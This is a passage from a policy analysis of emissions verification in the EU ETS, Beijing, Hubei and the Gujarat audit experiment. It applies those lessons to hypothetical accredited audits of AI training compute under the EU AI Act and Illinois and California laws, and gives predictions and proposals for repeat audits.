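Under this rule, an operator gets no credit for surrendering too many allowances in one year. Suppose the hypothetical cement works emits 400,000 tonnes a year and surrenders 410,000 allowances in the first year and 390,000 in the second. It has surrendered enough in total, but only 790,000 of its allowances count, so it is 10,000 short. When Calel and colleagues applied the legal test to the database, average non-compliance rose to 4%. Most of the difference disappeared once they allowed for regulators who counted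 earlier surpluses or accepted late allowances.

All these rates are calculated on the assumption that verified emissions are correct, so they do not measure the quality of verification. The same is true of the 99% compliance rate that the Commission cited to the Court of Auditors.

### Which enforcement practices mattered

Based on the official codes, the missing allowances should have led to at least €13 billion in fines, excluding 2005, but Calel and colleagues could verify only €2.1 billion. Some fines may not be public, and regulators cannot collect others because the operators are bankrupt. Even so, compliance was high despite weak enforcement, a pattern economists call Harrington's paradox.

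The size of the fine and the probability of enforcement together explained only 12% of the variation in non-compliance. Countries that punished a larger share of offenders had less non-compliance, with a correlation of −0.81, but this figure is partly a product of the method. Calel and colleagues set the probability of enforcement to 100% where a country had full compliance and took no enforcement action, which automatically pairs the lowest non-compliance with the highest probability of enforcement.

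They also compared regulators that used certain practices, or had the power to use them, with regulators that did not.

| Practice | Non-compliance compared with other regulators |
|---|---|
| Appointing verifiers | About the same |
| Training and supervising verifiers | Lower |
| Inspecting sites | Slightly higher |
| Publicly naming offenders | Lower |
| Suspending offenders' installations | Lower |
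| Heavier fines for reporting offences | About the same |

These are correlations, and some are hard to interpret. Regulators that inspect sites may have more non-compliance on record because they find more of it. Calel and colleagues looked more closely at public naming, which they expected to have the most effect on companies listed on a stock exchange and companies with headquarters in the same country. They found no such difference. But a press release may add little, because anyone can look up an operator's compliance in the database.

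The interviews offer a simpler explanation for the paradox. Regulators would often rather help operators obtain the missing allowances than fight them in court over fines. One regulator treated operators as compliant if they had surrendered allowances a year late because of a disagreement over reporting. French law requires a warning first, and an operator that complies within a month pays no penalty.

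Calel and colleagues also discuss a theoretical argument that bears on the Commission's advice to inspect risky plants more often. In a carbon market, every operator gains the price of one allowance by hiding one more tonne of emissions, so a regulator looking for deliberate cheating can do no better than inspect at random. But inspectors looking for honest mistakes still have reason to visit complex plants more often, because those plants have more meters and more fuels.

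### Corrections recorded in the database

Calel and colleagues tabulate compliance codes that contain some evidence on verification, but they do not analyse the codes for this purpose. Until the end of phase II, two of the codes identified installations whose verified emissions the competent authority had corrected after the 30 April deadline for surrendering allowances. Authorities made 228 such corrections for 2008, 214 for 2009, 69 for 2010 and 54 for 2011. The corrections affected about 2% of the installations with a code in both 2008 and 2009, and about 0.5% in 2011.

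The Court of Auditors found that, in phase II, none of the seven authorities it examined specifically checked the quality of verification reports. Yet some authorities made these corrections to several hundred verified totals, so a plant's verified emissions were not always final.

The 2% does not measure the share of reports with a material misstatement. A correction might fix a typing error in the registry or a mistake that the operator reported itself. The codes don't show whether the correction raised or lowered the total, or by how many tonnes. They also omit errors that the authority corrected before the deadline and errors that nobody found. For 494 of the 577 corrections for 2005 to 2012, the authority decided that the installation was still compliant, which suggests that the correction was small, that it lowered the total or that the operator had made up the difference.

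The fall from 228 to 54 could mean that reports improved or that authorities checked less. The count of zero for 2012 is probably an artefact of the database, which switched to marking corrected entries with a star in 2013, when operators submitted their 2012 reports.

### What the digits can reveal

Calel and colleagues also looked for signs of misreporting in the verified figures themselves, using Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, the first digit d occurs with a frequency of

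log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers start with 1, and only 4.6% start with 9. People who invent numbers tend to use the digits more evenly, so a departure from the law can be a sign of manipulation.

Verified emissions in the EU ETS fit Benford's law closely. Of the totals, 29.5% start with 1, and the average deviation across the nine digits is 0.13 percentage points. It is 0.4 points for installations that were short of allowances and 0.2 points for those with a surplus. This difference is only weak evidence of underreporting, though it is in the expected direction, because operators that must buy allowances may be more tempted to underreport. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far a set of digits departs from the law, was 11.4 for installations short of allowances and 3.8 for those with a surplus. With nine digits, chance alone would produce a value above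 15.5 one time in twenty, so neither group departs from the law by more than chance could explain.

Calel and colleagues found another suggestive pattern in the data for 2008, when the fine for each missing allowance rose from €40 to €100. The deviation from Benford's law rose slightly among installations that emitted less than 50,000 tonnes a year and fell among larger ones. Smaller installations may use less precise methods to measure their emissions, which makes an understatement easier to hide. Their operators may therefore have responded to the higher fine by under-reporting their emissions instead of openly surrendering too few allowances.

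However, 2008 was also the first year of phase II, when free allowances became scarcer, and the financial crisis was beginning to affect production. Dividing the plants by size is also a problem, because Benford's law works best for numbers that cover a wide range. A group that includes only plants emitting more than 50,000 tonnes, or only plants emitting less, need not follow the law even if every report is correct. Changes in production can also change the digits in such a group without any misreporting.

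The test also misses some of the most likely errors. If every operator underreported by 10%, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the figures by the same number does not affect whether they fit it. A cement works whose scale reads 1% low would not stand out either. The close fit is therefore some evidence against widespread use of made-up figures, but hardly any against consistent undermeasurement, and it cannot show which reports are wrong.

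A stronger test would compare verified emissions with data that the operator did not produce, such as satellite observations, independent chimney measurements or national fuel statistics. Calel and colleagues did not attempt this. The data would have to be very accurate. At the cement works, a satellite estimate with an error of 10% could not show whether the verifier had missed a misstatement of 5%. Continuous emissions monitors are another option. The United States required power plants to install them for its Acid Rain Program, a market in sulphur dioxide allowances, and Calel and colleagues cite evidence that such monitors reduced misreporting of sulphur dioxide by Chinese power plants.

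### Reports before and after verification

Researchers can also measure what verifiers change by comparing the operator's own figure with the verified one. Outsiders can't easily do this for the EU ETS, because corrected errors appear only in the verifier's internal files. Two of China's pilot carbon markets, which preceded the national system, kept both figures.

In Beijing, 403 organisations, including hospitals and universities as well as factories, reported their emissions for every year from 2012 to 2015. The average gap between their own figures and the verified ones fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei, an inland province with more heavy industry, the gap was 6% for 2014 and 5% for 2015, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 63 of Hubei's 164 firms had both figures for both years, and firms that file all their reports may be more careful than the rest.

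A smaller gap does not by itself mean that verification improved, because it depends on two things:

gap = error in the operator's report × share of the error that the verifier finds

Suppose that reports were originally wrong by 20% and verifiers found 85% of the error, which gives a gap of 17%. The gap would fall to 4% if operators reduced their errors to about 4.7% and verifiers stayed as thorough, or if reports were still wrong by 20% and verifiers found only a fifth of the error.

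In Beijing, better reporting by organisations is a more likely explanation than more lenient verifiers. The average number of mistakes that verifiers listed per report fell from 3.7 to 1.9, mainly because organisations made fewer careless mistakes and misunderstood the rules less often. Some early errors were very large but easy to avoid repeating, such as unit conversion mistakes that made a total up to 1,000 times too high. Most of the improvement also came while the city government was still choosing and paying the verifiers, so they had little reason to please the organisations they checked.

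Researchers found no evidence of deliberate misreporting in either market. This is only partly reassuring, because they had the verified figures but no independent measurement of emissions. If an organisation hid a fuel from its verifier, both figures would be equally wrong and the gap between them would be zero.

### European companies without assurance

Every installation in the EU ETS needs a verifier, so there is no unverified group for comparison. Large European companies also publish climate figures for investors, covering their operations worldwide. Outside assurance of these figures was largely voluntary between 2017 and 2021, so assured figures can be compared with unassured ones.

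A comparison of companies with and without assurance, adjusted for differences such as size, debt and sector, suggests that those without it underreport their direct emissions. The published estimate is that average reported emissions would be 4.5% to almost 8% higher if every company obtained assurance than if none did. There was little or no difference for emissions from purchased electricity, which are easier to calculate because companies can use bills and contracts.

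The size of the estimate for direct emissions is doubtful. The analysis uses the natural logarithm of each company's emissions, and the percentages appear to be shares of the average logarithm rather than of the average number of tonnes. The average logarithm is 10, so 4.5% of it is 0.45. An increase of 0.45 in the logarithm means about 57% more emissions, and an increase of 0.8 would more than double them. If underreporting explained the whole difference, companies without assurance would be omitting more than a third, and possibly more than half, of their emissions. More plausibly, heavy emitters buy assurance more often, for reasons that the adjustments only partly capture.

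Even a correct estimate would not show that verifiers in the EU ETS catch most errors. It would compare some checking with none, but checks are compulsory in the EU ETS, so the important question is how well they work. Many of the companies also bought only "limited" assurance, which requires less evidence than the "reasonable" assurance that the AVR requires. Assured figures could also be higher because assurance firms prefer cautious estimates, which are not necessarily more accurate.

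### The Gujarat experiment

Neither comparison shows whether verifiers are more lenient because their clients choose and pay them. In *Intermediaries and complexity*, a qualitative case study of the EU ETS, Herman (2024) sees a risk that private intermediaries become too close to the companies they deal with. To measure such an effect, researchers need to compare auditors who depend on their clients with otherwise identical auditors who do not.

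*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a closely related field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

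The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund paid 45,000 rupees |
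| Second measurement | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges usually visited a plant within a couple of weeks after the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

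Under the ordinary system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked compliant but not suspiciously clean. On average, auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations below the colleges' (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The researchers did not choose all of these plants at random but favoured those whose auditors also worked under the reformed system, so the 29% may not be exact for the whole region.

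The reform made the auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, a fall of 23 percentage points. Their readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap with the colleges' readings.

Better auditing led to lower emissions as well as more accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

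Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), and they too reported more truthfully under the reformed system. Better auditors signing up for the reform therefore does not fully explain the result. The result also counts against the idea that auditors are biased mainly because they lack skill or cannot help sympathising with clients, since the same firms could measure accurately when they had reason to.

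### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending client payment, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and second measurements together for every plant in the reformed group. They added the reward for accuracy a year later, and a comparison of the two years suggests that it helped further. But this comparison is not experimental, so the change may also reflect auditors improving with practice or becoming more certain that someone would check their work.

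The size of the fee alone might explain part of the result. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than the 24,000 that plants usually paid. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. A fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover a proper audit, whoever paid it.

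The researchers argue that each part depended on the others. If a central fund pays auditors well but nobody checks them, a plant can bribe them. If someone checks them but the plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor can win business by being known as lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, they may invent the readings. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment did not test the parts separately.

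Beijing later changed one of these conditions in the opposite direction, requiring organisations to choose and pay their own verifiers from the 2015 reports onward. The gap between organisations' own figures and the verified ones stayed at 4%. Organisations that changed verifier did not tend to pick a more lenient one, although they could have, since verifiers differed in strictness. One verifier's results were about 6 percentage points less favourable to organisations than those of the largest verifier.

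However, the Beijing government introduced new checks at the same time. Three experts rated each verification report, and a second verifier revisited about a third of the organisations at public expense. These checks could have made verifiers stricter and so offset any leniency caused by client payment. The data also cover only one year under the new arrangement, and verifiers may need longer to learn which findings lose them clients.

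Duflo and colleagues also cite research that compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This fits the view that client payment affects judgement, though the agencies may have differed in other ways.

### A similar test in Europe

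Operators in the EU ETS normally choose their own verifiers, but Calel and colleagues report that seven national regulators had the power to appoint them, and that regulators had this power in 35% of the country-years in their data. Seven of 31 countries could make up at most about 24% of all country-years, so the 35% presumably excludes those with missing information.

They used this variation to adapt a test from Gujarat, where dishonest auditors reported readings just below the pollution limit. The EU ETS has no such limit, but an operator that emits less than its free allocation does not have to buy allowances, so it may want to report a total just below that allocation. If appointed verifiers were stricter, fewer reports should fall just below the free allocation and more just above it.

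Calel and colleagues found that neither the power to appoint verifiers nor supervising them had a significant effect. If anything, regulators with the power to appoint received slightly more reports just below the free allocation. Only site inspections were associated with the expected pattern. Even if none of the three practices had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result in three independent tests would be about 14%, and Calel and colleagues themselves warn against reading much into the inspection result.

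The result for appointment does not contradict the Gujarat experiment. Regulators did not receive the power to appoint verifiers at random, and some may never have used it. Comparing emissions with the free allocation is also a weak test for cheating, since hiding a tonne saves an allowance whatever the plant's total emissions. If the cement works had 300,000 free allowances and emitted 400,000 tonnes, it would gain from reporting 390,000, even though that is still far above its allocation. Finally, the power to appoint verifiers is only one part of the Gujarat reform, and the researchers there considered assignment insufficient on its own.

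### How far the results carry over

Plants in Gujarat choose their auditor and can choose another next time, as in the EU ETS, and this is the similarity that matters most for client payment. Gujarat also had formal safeguards. An audit firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, needed recertification every two years and could lose its certificate over inaccurate reports. The limit on repeat clients was stricter than the AVR's, which applies only to the individual lead auditor. These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting, so similar safeguards in the EU ETS are not strong evidence that its verifiers resist pressure.

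Operators in the EU can also have a large incentive to influence their verifiers. If the cement works underreported its emissions by 4%, it would stay below the 5% materiality threshold and save 16,000 allowances a year, worth about €1.1 million at €70 each. The Italian operator that replaced a critical verifier with one that reported no findings may have been seeking such savings, though the file does not show this.

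The share of false reports in Gujarat is a poor guide to the share in the EU. Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution on the day they visited, and nobody could repeat the measurement later. Verifiers in the EU ETS check a yearly total against invoices, meter readings and earlier reports. Much of this evidence still exists if an authority asks for it later, so inventing a figure is riskier. The board in Gujarat also reviewed most audit reports only as a formality, while some European authorities analyse every emissions report in detail. Having clients pay their auditors probably does more harm where the auditor's reading is the only evidence and nobody expects to use it.

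Evidence on carbon credits is less directly relevant to the EU ETS, although Duflo and colleagues count carbon credits among the markets in which the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Each credit represents a tonne of emissions that a project is supposed to have prevented. From 2008, operators in the EU ETS could use credits from projects under two United Nations schemes in place of some allowances, and by 2020 they had used about 1.6 billion tonnes' worth. Calel and colleagues describe applications that claimed reductions where there were none, and cite evidence that several auditors had failed to examine applications properly.

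These failures show that accredited auditors can pass bad claims on a large scale, but auditors of credits have a harder task than EU ETS verifiers. If a developer claims credits for replacing coal with wood, the auditor must judge how much coal the plant would have burned without the project, which cannot be checked against invoices. The verifier of the cement works only has to find out how much coal it burned. An error rate among credits, in these schemes or in voluntary markets, therefore combines the effect of auditors being paid by their clients with the difficulty of estimating what would have happened without the project, and cannot be applied to the EU ETS.

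The most transferable finding is the value of a second measurement that the auditor cannot predict. In Gujarat, engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of readings under the reformed system, and false reports became much rarer. In Beijing, verification does not appear to have worsened when organisations began to pay for it, while second verifiers were revisiting about a third of them. European authorities mostly compare documents, and Germany's detailed analysis of 27% of reports is also done without a second visit to the plant. Neither case shows what second visits would achieve in the EU ETS, but both suggest that a regulator can limit the harm from clients paying their auditors without paying for every audit.

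## What the record predicts for accredited audits of training compute

The European Union and Illinois both impose duties on AI developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute. Developers calculate their models' training compute themselves, and neither jurisdiction requires an accredited auditor to check the figure. If either added such a requirement, the arrangement would closely resemble the EU ETS. The ETS is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting how such audits would work, although some of the differences between the two are large.

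### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should include an estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer reached it, but it doesn't need to include an auditor's opinion.

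The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes closer to a system of audits. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and must hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the law's requirements on frameworks and related disclosures. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

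The Illinois auditor does not have to check the compute figure that determines whether the law applies to a developer. A developer that wrongly put its largest model at 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would conclude that it needed no auditor. If a company accepts that it is covered, a diligent auditor might ask whether its other models have also crossed the threshold, but the law does not require this.

Illinois auditors do not need accreditation either. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with technical experts on the safety of such models, but the law names no public body to test this in advance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer may still hire a different auditor the next year.

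The text of California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars unregistered firms from auditing the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors supply their own information for the registry, and the state must declare that registration is not an endorsement. The registry will therefore resemble an accreditation body's public database, but auditors will not have to pass the tests that verifiers must pass to be listed in one.

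The second law is closer to accreditation. Under *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to a California State Senate press release, the framework is voluntary, and the organisations must use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, which might have persuaded many to take part, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention such protection.

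| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Outside check | Does the check cover compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | None for the compute estimate | No, though the Commission can examine the estimate itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly independent audit | Not expressly |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, with a registry due by 1 January 2029 | Registers auditors but requires no new audits | Not expressly |
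| California SB 813 | Enacted, with action by the agency due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary assessments | No, it concerns AI risks |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes going further than these laws. It sets out a scale of AI Assurance Levels, calls for independent, expert auditors with deep access to information, and discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. The EU could also adapt rules it already has. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets out how national bodies accredit, oversee and remove the verifiers who check the emissions of imported goods. It was published on 22 December 2025, ten days before the first imports it concerns. The EU can evidently write accreditation rules for a new kind of verifier, but accreditation bodies would still need assessors who understand how developers train AI models.

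### How a developer calculates training compute

The simplest method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed. It is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data or for each other.

Suppose a developer uses 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 90 days. At full speed they would perform 3.11 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is about 1.24 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation and 0.93 × 10²⁵ at 30%, and it crosses the EU threshold of 10²⁵ at about 32%. Whether the developer has to notify the Commission therefore depends on the utilisation assumed.

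Outsiders rarely know the utilisation. When the European Commission estimated the compute of two existing models from their published chip-hours, it assumed 50% utilisation. The same assumption would give an estimate of 1.56 × 10²⁵ for the hypothetical run.

The developer can do better, because it knows how much training the chips completed. For large language models of a common type, the Commission accepts a second formula:

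training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. If the hypothetical model had 200 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which implies a utilisation of about 39%. A developer that claimed 30% would have to explain why its records showed 10 trillion tokens instead of 7.8 trillion. An auditor with access to both sets of records could notice the discrepancy, much as an emissions authority can compare reported fuel with suppliers' deliveries, although here both sets come from the developer.

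Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 0.96 × 10²⁵ would be within this margin even if the true total were 1.24 × 10²⁵. The materiality threshold at the cement works is only 5%. A wide margin makes sense for a forecast, and the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run starts. It would be too wide for an audit of a finished run, because the auditor would have to accept figures on both sides of the 10²⁵ threshold.

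Deciding which operations to count may cause more trouble than counting them. The Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (model-generated training examples), even for examples the developer discards, unless the data are public. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, treats auxiliary models as a separate case study in its work on training compute.

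Suppose the developer with 0.93 × 10²⁵ operations used another 0.1 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. The total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. If it classified the extra work as a failed experiment, it would stay below the threshold. The chips would have performed much the same operations either way, so the auditor would have to find out what the developer did with the results. The sugar refinery's missing tonnes also came from a mistake about what to count.

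Illinois law defines the total differently. It includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning, but doesn't mention synthetic data. It counts both integer and floating-point operations. The same model could therefore have two correct totals, and an auditor would have to know which one to check.

A developer whose estimate is below 10²⁵ does not have to notify the Commission, although it should keep monitoring its compute. Auditors who checked only notifications would miss the developers with the most to gain from an underestimate. Every plant in the EU ETS files a report, however little it emits. A compute audit would need similarly broad coverage, for example of every run above 0.5 × 10²⁵.

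### How the two settings differ

The table compares verification of installations in the EU ETS with a hypothetical system of compute audits. The figures of 20 reports and six auditors are assumptions.

| | EU ETS | Compute audits |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 8,704 installations in 2024 | 20 |
| Auditors | 94 accredited | 6 |
| Evidence | Meters, invoices and suppliers' records | Mostly the developer's own logs, plus bills if it rents chips |
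| Gain from underreporting | One allowance for every tonne | None unless the total falls below a threshold |
| Sensitive information | Production data | Model size, training data and efficiency |
| Experience | Verified reports since 2005 | Commission guidelines since 2025 |
| Repetition | The same plant every year | Usually a new model each time |

The incentive to misreport is concentrated near the threshold. A developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ could get below it by hiding about 9% of its compute, which it could do by slightly understating utilisation. A developer at 5 × 10²⁵ would have to hide more than 80%, and would practically need to fabricate records of a different training run. A compute regulator could therefore concentrate its checks for misreporting on runs close to the threshold, which a carbon market regulator can't do. The Gujarat audits are a closer comparison here than carbon markets,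 because many of the false readings there were just below the pollution limit.

Chips and training software can record their own activity in great detail, which is an advantage over a fuel scale that needs recalibrating, but the developer controls these logs. Electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud invoices are harder for the developer to alter, though they mostly show that chips were busy, not which model they were training. If a developer with 10,000 chips said that 4,000 of them had worked on a particular model, the electricity bill could not prove the claim wrong.

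Secrecy could leave little in an auditor's files for anyone who later wants to review the audit. To protect valuable secrets, Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to copy or remove documents, restrict their note-taking and make them work on the premises. The Court of Auditors discovered the French verifiers' omissions by examining their internal files. California requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, which a firm working under both laws might find difficult if a developer refused to let it copy anything.

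A regulator also has fewer chances to find a mistake in a training run than in the emissions of a plant that reports every year, because a developer may train a given model only once. The developer may well repeat a bad method of estimating utilisation on its next model, however.

### Six predictions

The table gives six predictions for the first five years of a hypothetical EU or US state law requiring compute audits by accredited firms that developers choose and pay. Each percentage is a rough judgement of how likely the prediction is to come true.

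| Prediction | Confidence | It would be wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures improve before anyone shows that the figures are accurate | 85% | The regulator published an error rate based on its own recalculations |
| The regulator accepts most audit opinions without examining the files behind them | 60% | It examined the files of at least half of the audits |
| The number of findings depends more on the auditor and the regulator than on developers' accuracy | 75% | Different auditors reported similar findings from the same records |
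| Most problems that the regulator notices never become formal complaints to the accreditation body | 60% | The accreditation body received most of them in writing |
| No more than two sanctions occur | 90% | Accreditation bodies imposed three or more |
| Auditors pass understated figures near the threshold that an independent checker would reject | 65% | Random second checks found no such figures |

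Audit procedures are easier to improve than the accuracy of the audited figures, and the improvement is easier to observe. By 2014 the EU ETS had better accreditation and more uniform verification reports, but there is still no published estimate of the share of reports that are materially wrong. Compute audits would probably also improve their procedures first, with a template and a list of accredited firms in the first year or two. But recalculating 20 compute figures is far less work than rechecking thousands of plants, so a determined regulator could publish an error rate almost at once.

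Authorities in the EU ETS relied heavily on verifiers in phase II, and some still did in 2014. This record supports only moderate confidence that compute regulators would rely as heavily on auditors, because 14 authorities, most of them with small systems, said they had analysed every installation report in detail for 2024. A regulator with 20 compute reports might also analyse each one in detail, especially if politicians took an interest. Under the Illinois law, however, the authorities receive a redacted audit report and have no express right to the auditor's working papers.

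Croatia's and Germany's returns show variation in EU ETS findings that differences between plants can hardly explain, and Beijing's verifiers also differed in strictness. Compute auditors would start with less agreement on methods. The Commission expects that outside evaluators of AI models may at first use inconsistent methods. In Illinois, auditors have to judge whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which two auditors could reasonably interpret differently. Central enforcement would reduce some of this variation in the EU, because only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it would not make the auditors equally strict.

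The regulator would have to send complaints about auditors to the accreditation body. In 2014, only two of the ten countries that had found a problem with a verifier reported it to the accreditation body. If there were six auditors, officials would know them all personally, which would make them more likely to telephone about a problem instead of filing a formal complaint. A government could remove this step by letting the regulator accredit auditors itself, but Italy had such an arrangement in phase II and did not regularly assess its verifiers.

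California offers a better reason to doubt this prediction. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency that keeps the registry, and auditors will be barred from punishing employees who do so. A junior auditor who saw a colleague accept an implausible utilisation figure could report it without waiting for the regulator to notice. But if the agency finds that an accounting firm has broken the rules, it has to refer the case to the state's accountancy board, which again raises the problem of getting two bodies to cooperate.

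Sanctions will probably be rare even if supervision is good. If each of six auditors had the same 3% yearly chance of a sanction as verifiers in the EU ETS, there would be a 93% chance of two or fewer sanctions in five years. Suspending one auditor would also remove a sixth of total audit capacity, and the remaining five might have conflicts of interest or lack security clearance for a particular developer. A public scandal could overcome a regulator's reluctance to suspend an auditor, since a false compute figure for a well-known AI model would attract far more attention than a ceramics plant's omission of a diesel generator.

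The evidence on leniency is mixed. The Gujarat reform made auditors more truthful, but the power to appoint verifiers had no measurable effect in Europe. Compute auditors would have more to lose from offending a client, since six firms sharing 20 reports would have only three or four each, and one developer might account for most of a firm's compute work. Illinois's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result would not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor next time. But developers whose models are far above the threshold have little reason to want a lenient auditor. If nearly all 20 runs were far above it, there might be no understated figures near the threshold.

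### Why counting failures would not settle the matter

A government would learn very little about how well the system works by counting rejected reports and sanctioned auditors, because both would be rare. Authorities in the EU ETS rejected about 0.4% of installation reports for 2024. At EU ETS rates, 20 compute reports a year would produce one rejection about every 12 years, and six auditors would produce one sanction about every five years.

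The table shows what a regulator could expect over five years, or 100 reports.

| Share of reports rejected | Expected rejections in five years | Chance of none at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, as in the EU ETS | 0.4 | 65% |
| 0.9%, twice as many | 0.9 | 43% |
| 4.3%, ten times as many | 4.3 | 1% |

Five years without a rejection would hardly distinguish the EU ETS rate from one twice as high, because it would be only about 1.5 times as likely at the EU ETS rate. It would be evidence against a rate ten times that of the EU ETS, but only if the regulator checked as carefully as EU ETS authorities do.

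A single rejection would be almost as hard to interpret. Even at the EU ETS rate, there is about a 16% chance of at least one rejection in any two years. But if the regulator rejected one report in the second year, the rate for those two years would be 2.5%, about six times that of the EU ETS, and critics could call the system a failure.

Sanctions have the same problem. At the EU ETS rate, there would be a 38% chance that none of six auditors would be sanctioned in five years. If accreditation bodies did impose sanctions, the reasons would matter more than the number. For example, suspending an auditor for avoiding observation would not show that any compute figure was wrong.

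### Checking the audits again

A regulator could learn much more by having a second team repeat some audits from the original records. It could pick finished runs at random, as the Gujarat reform did with readings, and have the team recalculate total compute from the chip logs and from the number of training tokens, without seeing the first auditor's result.

Even with only 20 reports, a small sample would often miss material errors. If four reports were materially wrong, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 72% of the time. If two were wrong, the chance would be 45%. The regulator could avoid this uncertainty by repeating all 20 audits, which would show how many of that year's reports were wrong, provided the second team could recognise the errors.

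Repeat audits would cost little compared with training. If each took 400 hours at €200 an hour, it would cost €80,000. Repeating five would cost €400,000 a year, and repeating all 20 would cost €1.6 million. The computing alone for the hypothetical 90-day run, 8.64 million chip-hours at €2 each, would have cost about €17 million, so a repeat audit would add less than 0.5%. There are so few reports that failure counts are nearly useless, but this also makes it affordable to check every report twice. The EU ETS could not do this for 8,704 installations without roughly doubling the cost of verification.

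The second team could also test the most important assumption directly. If the developer kept its software and saved copies of the model from different stages, it could rerun a randomly chosen hour of training while the team measured utilisation. With 4,000 chips at €2 per chip per hour, this would cost €8,000. If the original run had often broken down, an uninterrupted hour would overstate its average utilisation, so the team would also have to check the logs for stoppages. The test would not settle which other work to count.

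Secrecy would be a larger obstacle than money. With a second team, more people would know how the developer trains its models, and a private firm might work for a competitor the following year. The regulator could use its own staff, but it would have to pay enough to recruit people whom AI developers also want to hire. Developers might accept the extra access more readily if the team worked on their premises, although the team would need to keep enough records for others to review its work.

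The regulator could also measure the auditors by planting errors. It could prepare files for imaginary training runs, hide ten mistakes in each, and give one file to each of the six auditors. If they found 48 of the 60 mistakes, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, give or take about ten percentage points. This rate cannot be estimated from failure counts. But auditors who knew they were being tested would probably work harder than usual, and the test would not show whether they report what they find when a client is paying.

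### The case against the analogy

The strongest reason to distrust these predictions is the difference in scale. Many failures in the EU ETS arose because it involved thousands of plants and dozens of authorities, with inspectors who covered several environmental laws and verifiers who worked in several countries. A regulator that received only 20 reports on training compute could assign an official to each one. It might supervise developers continuously, as some regulators do with large banks, and have little need for an accreditation body to tell it which auditors are good. This mainly weakens the predictions about unexamined files and missing complaints, so they have the lowest confidence.

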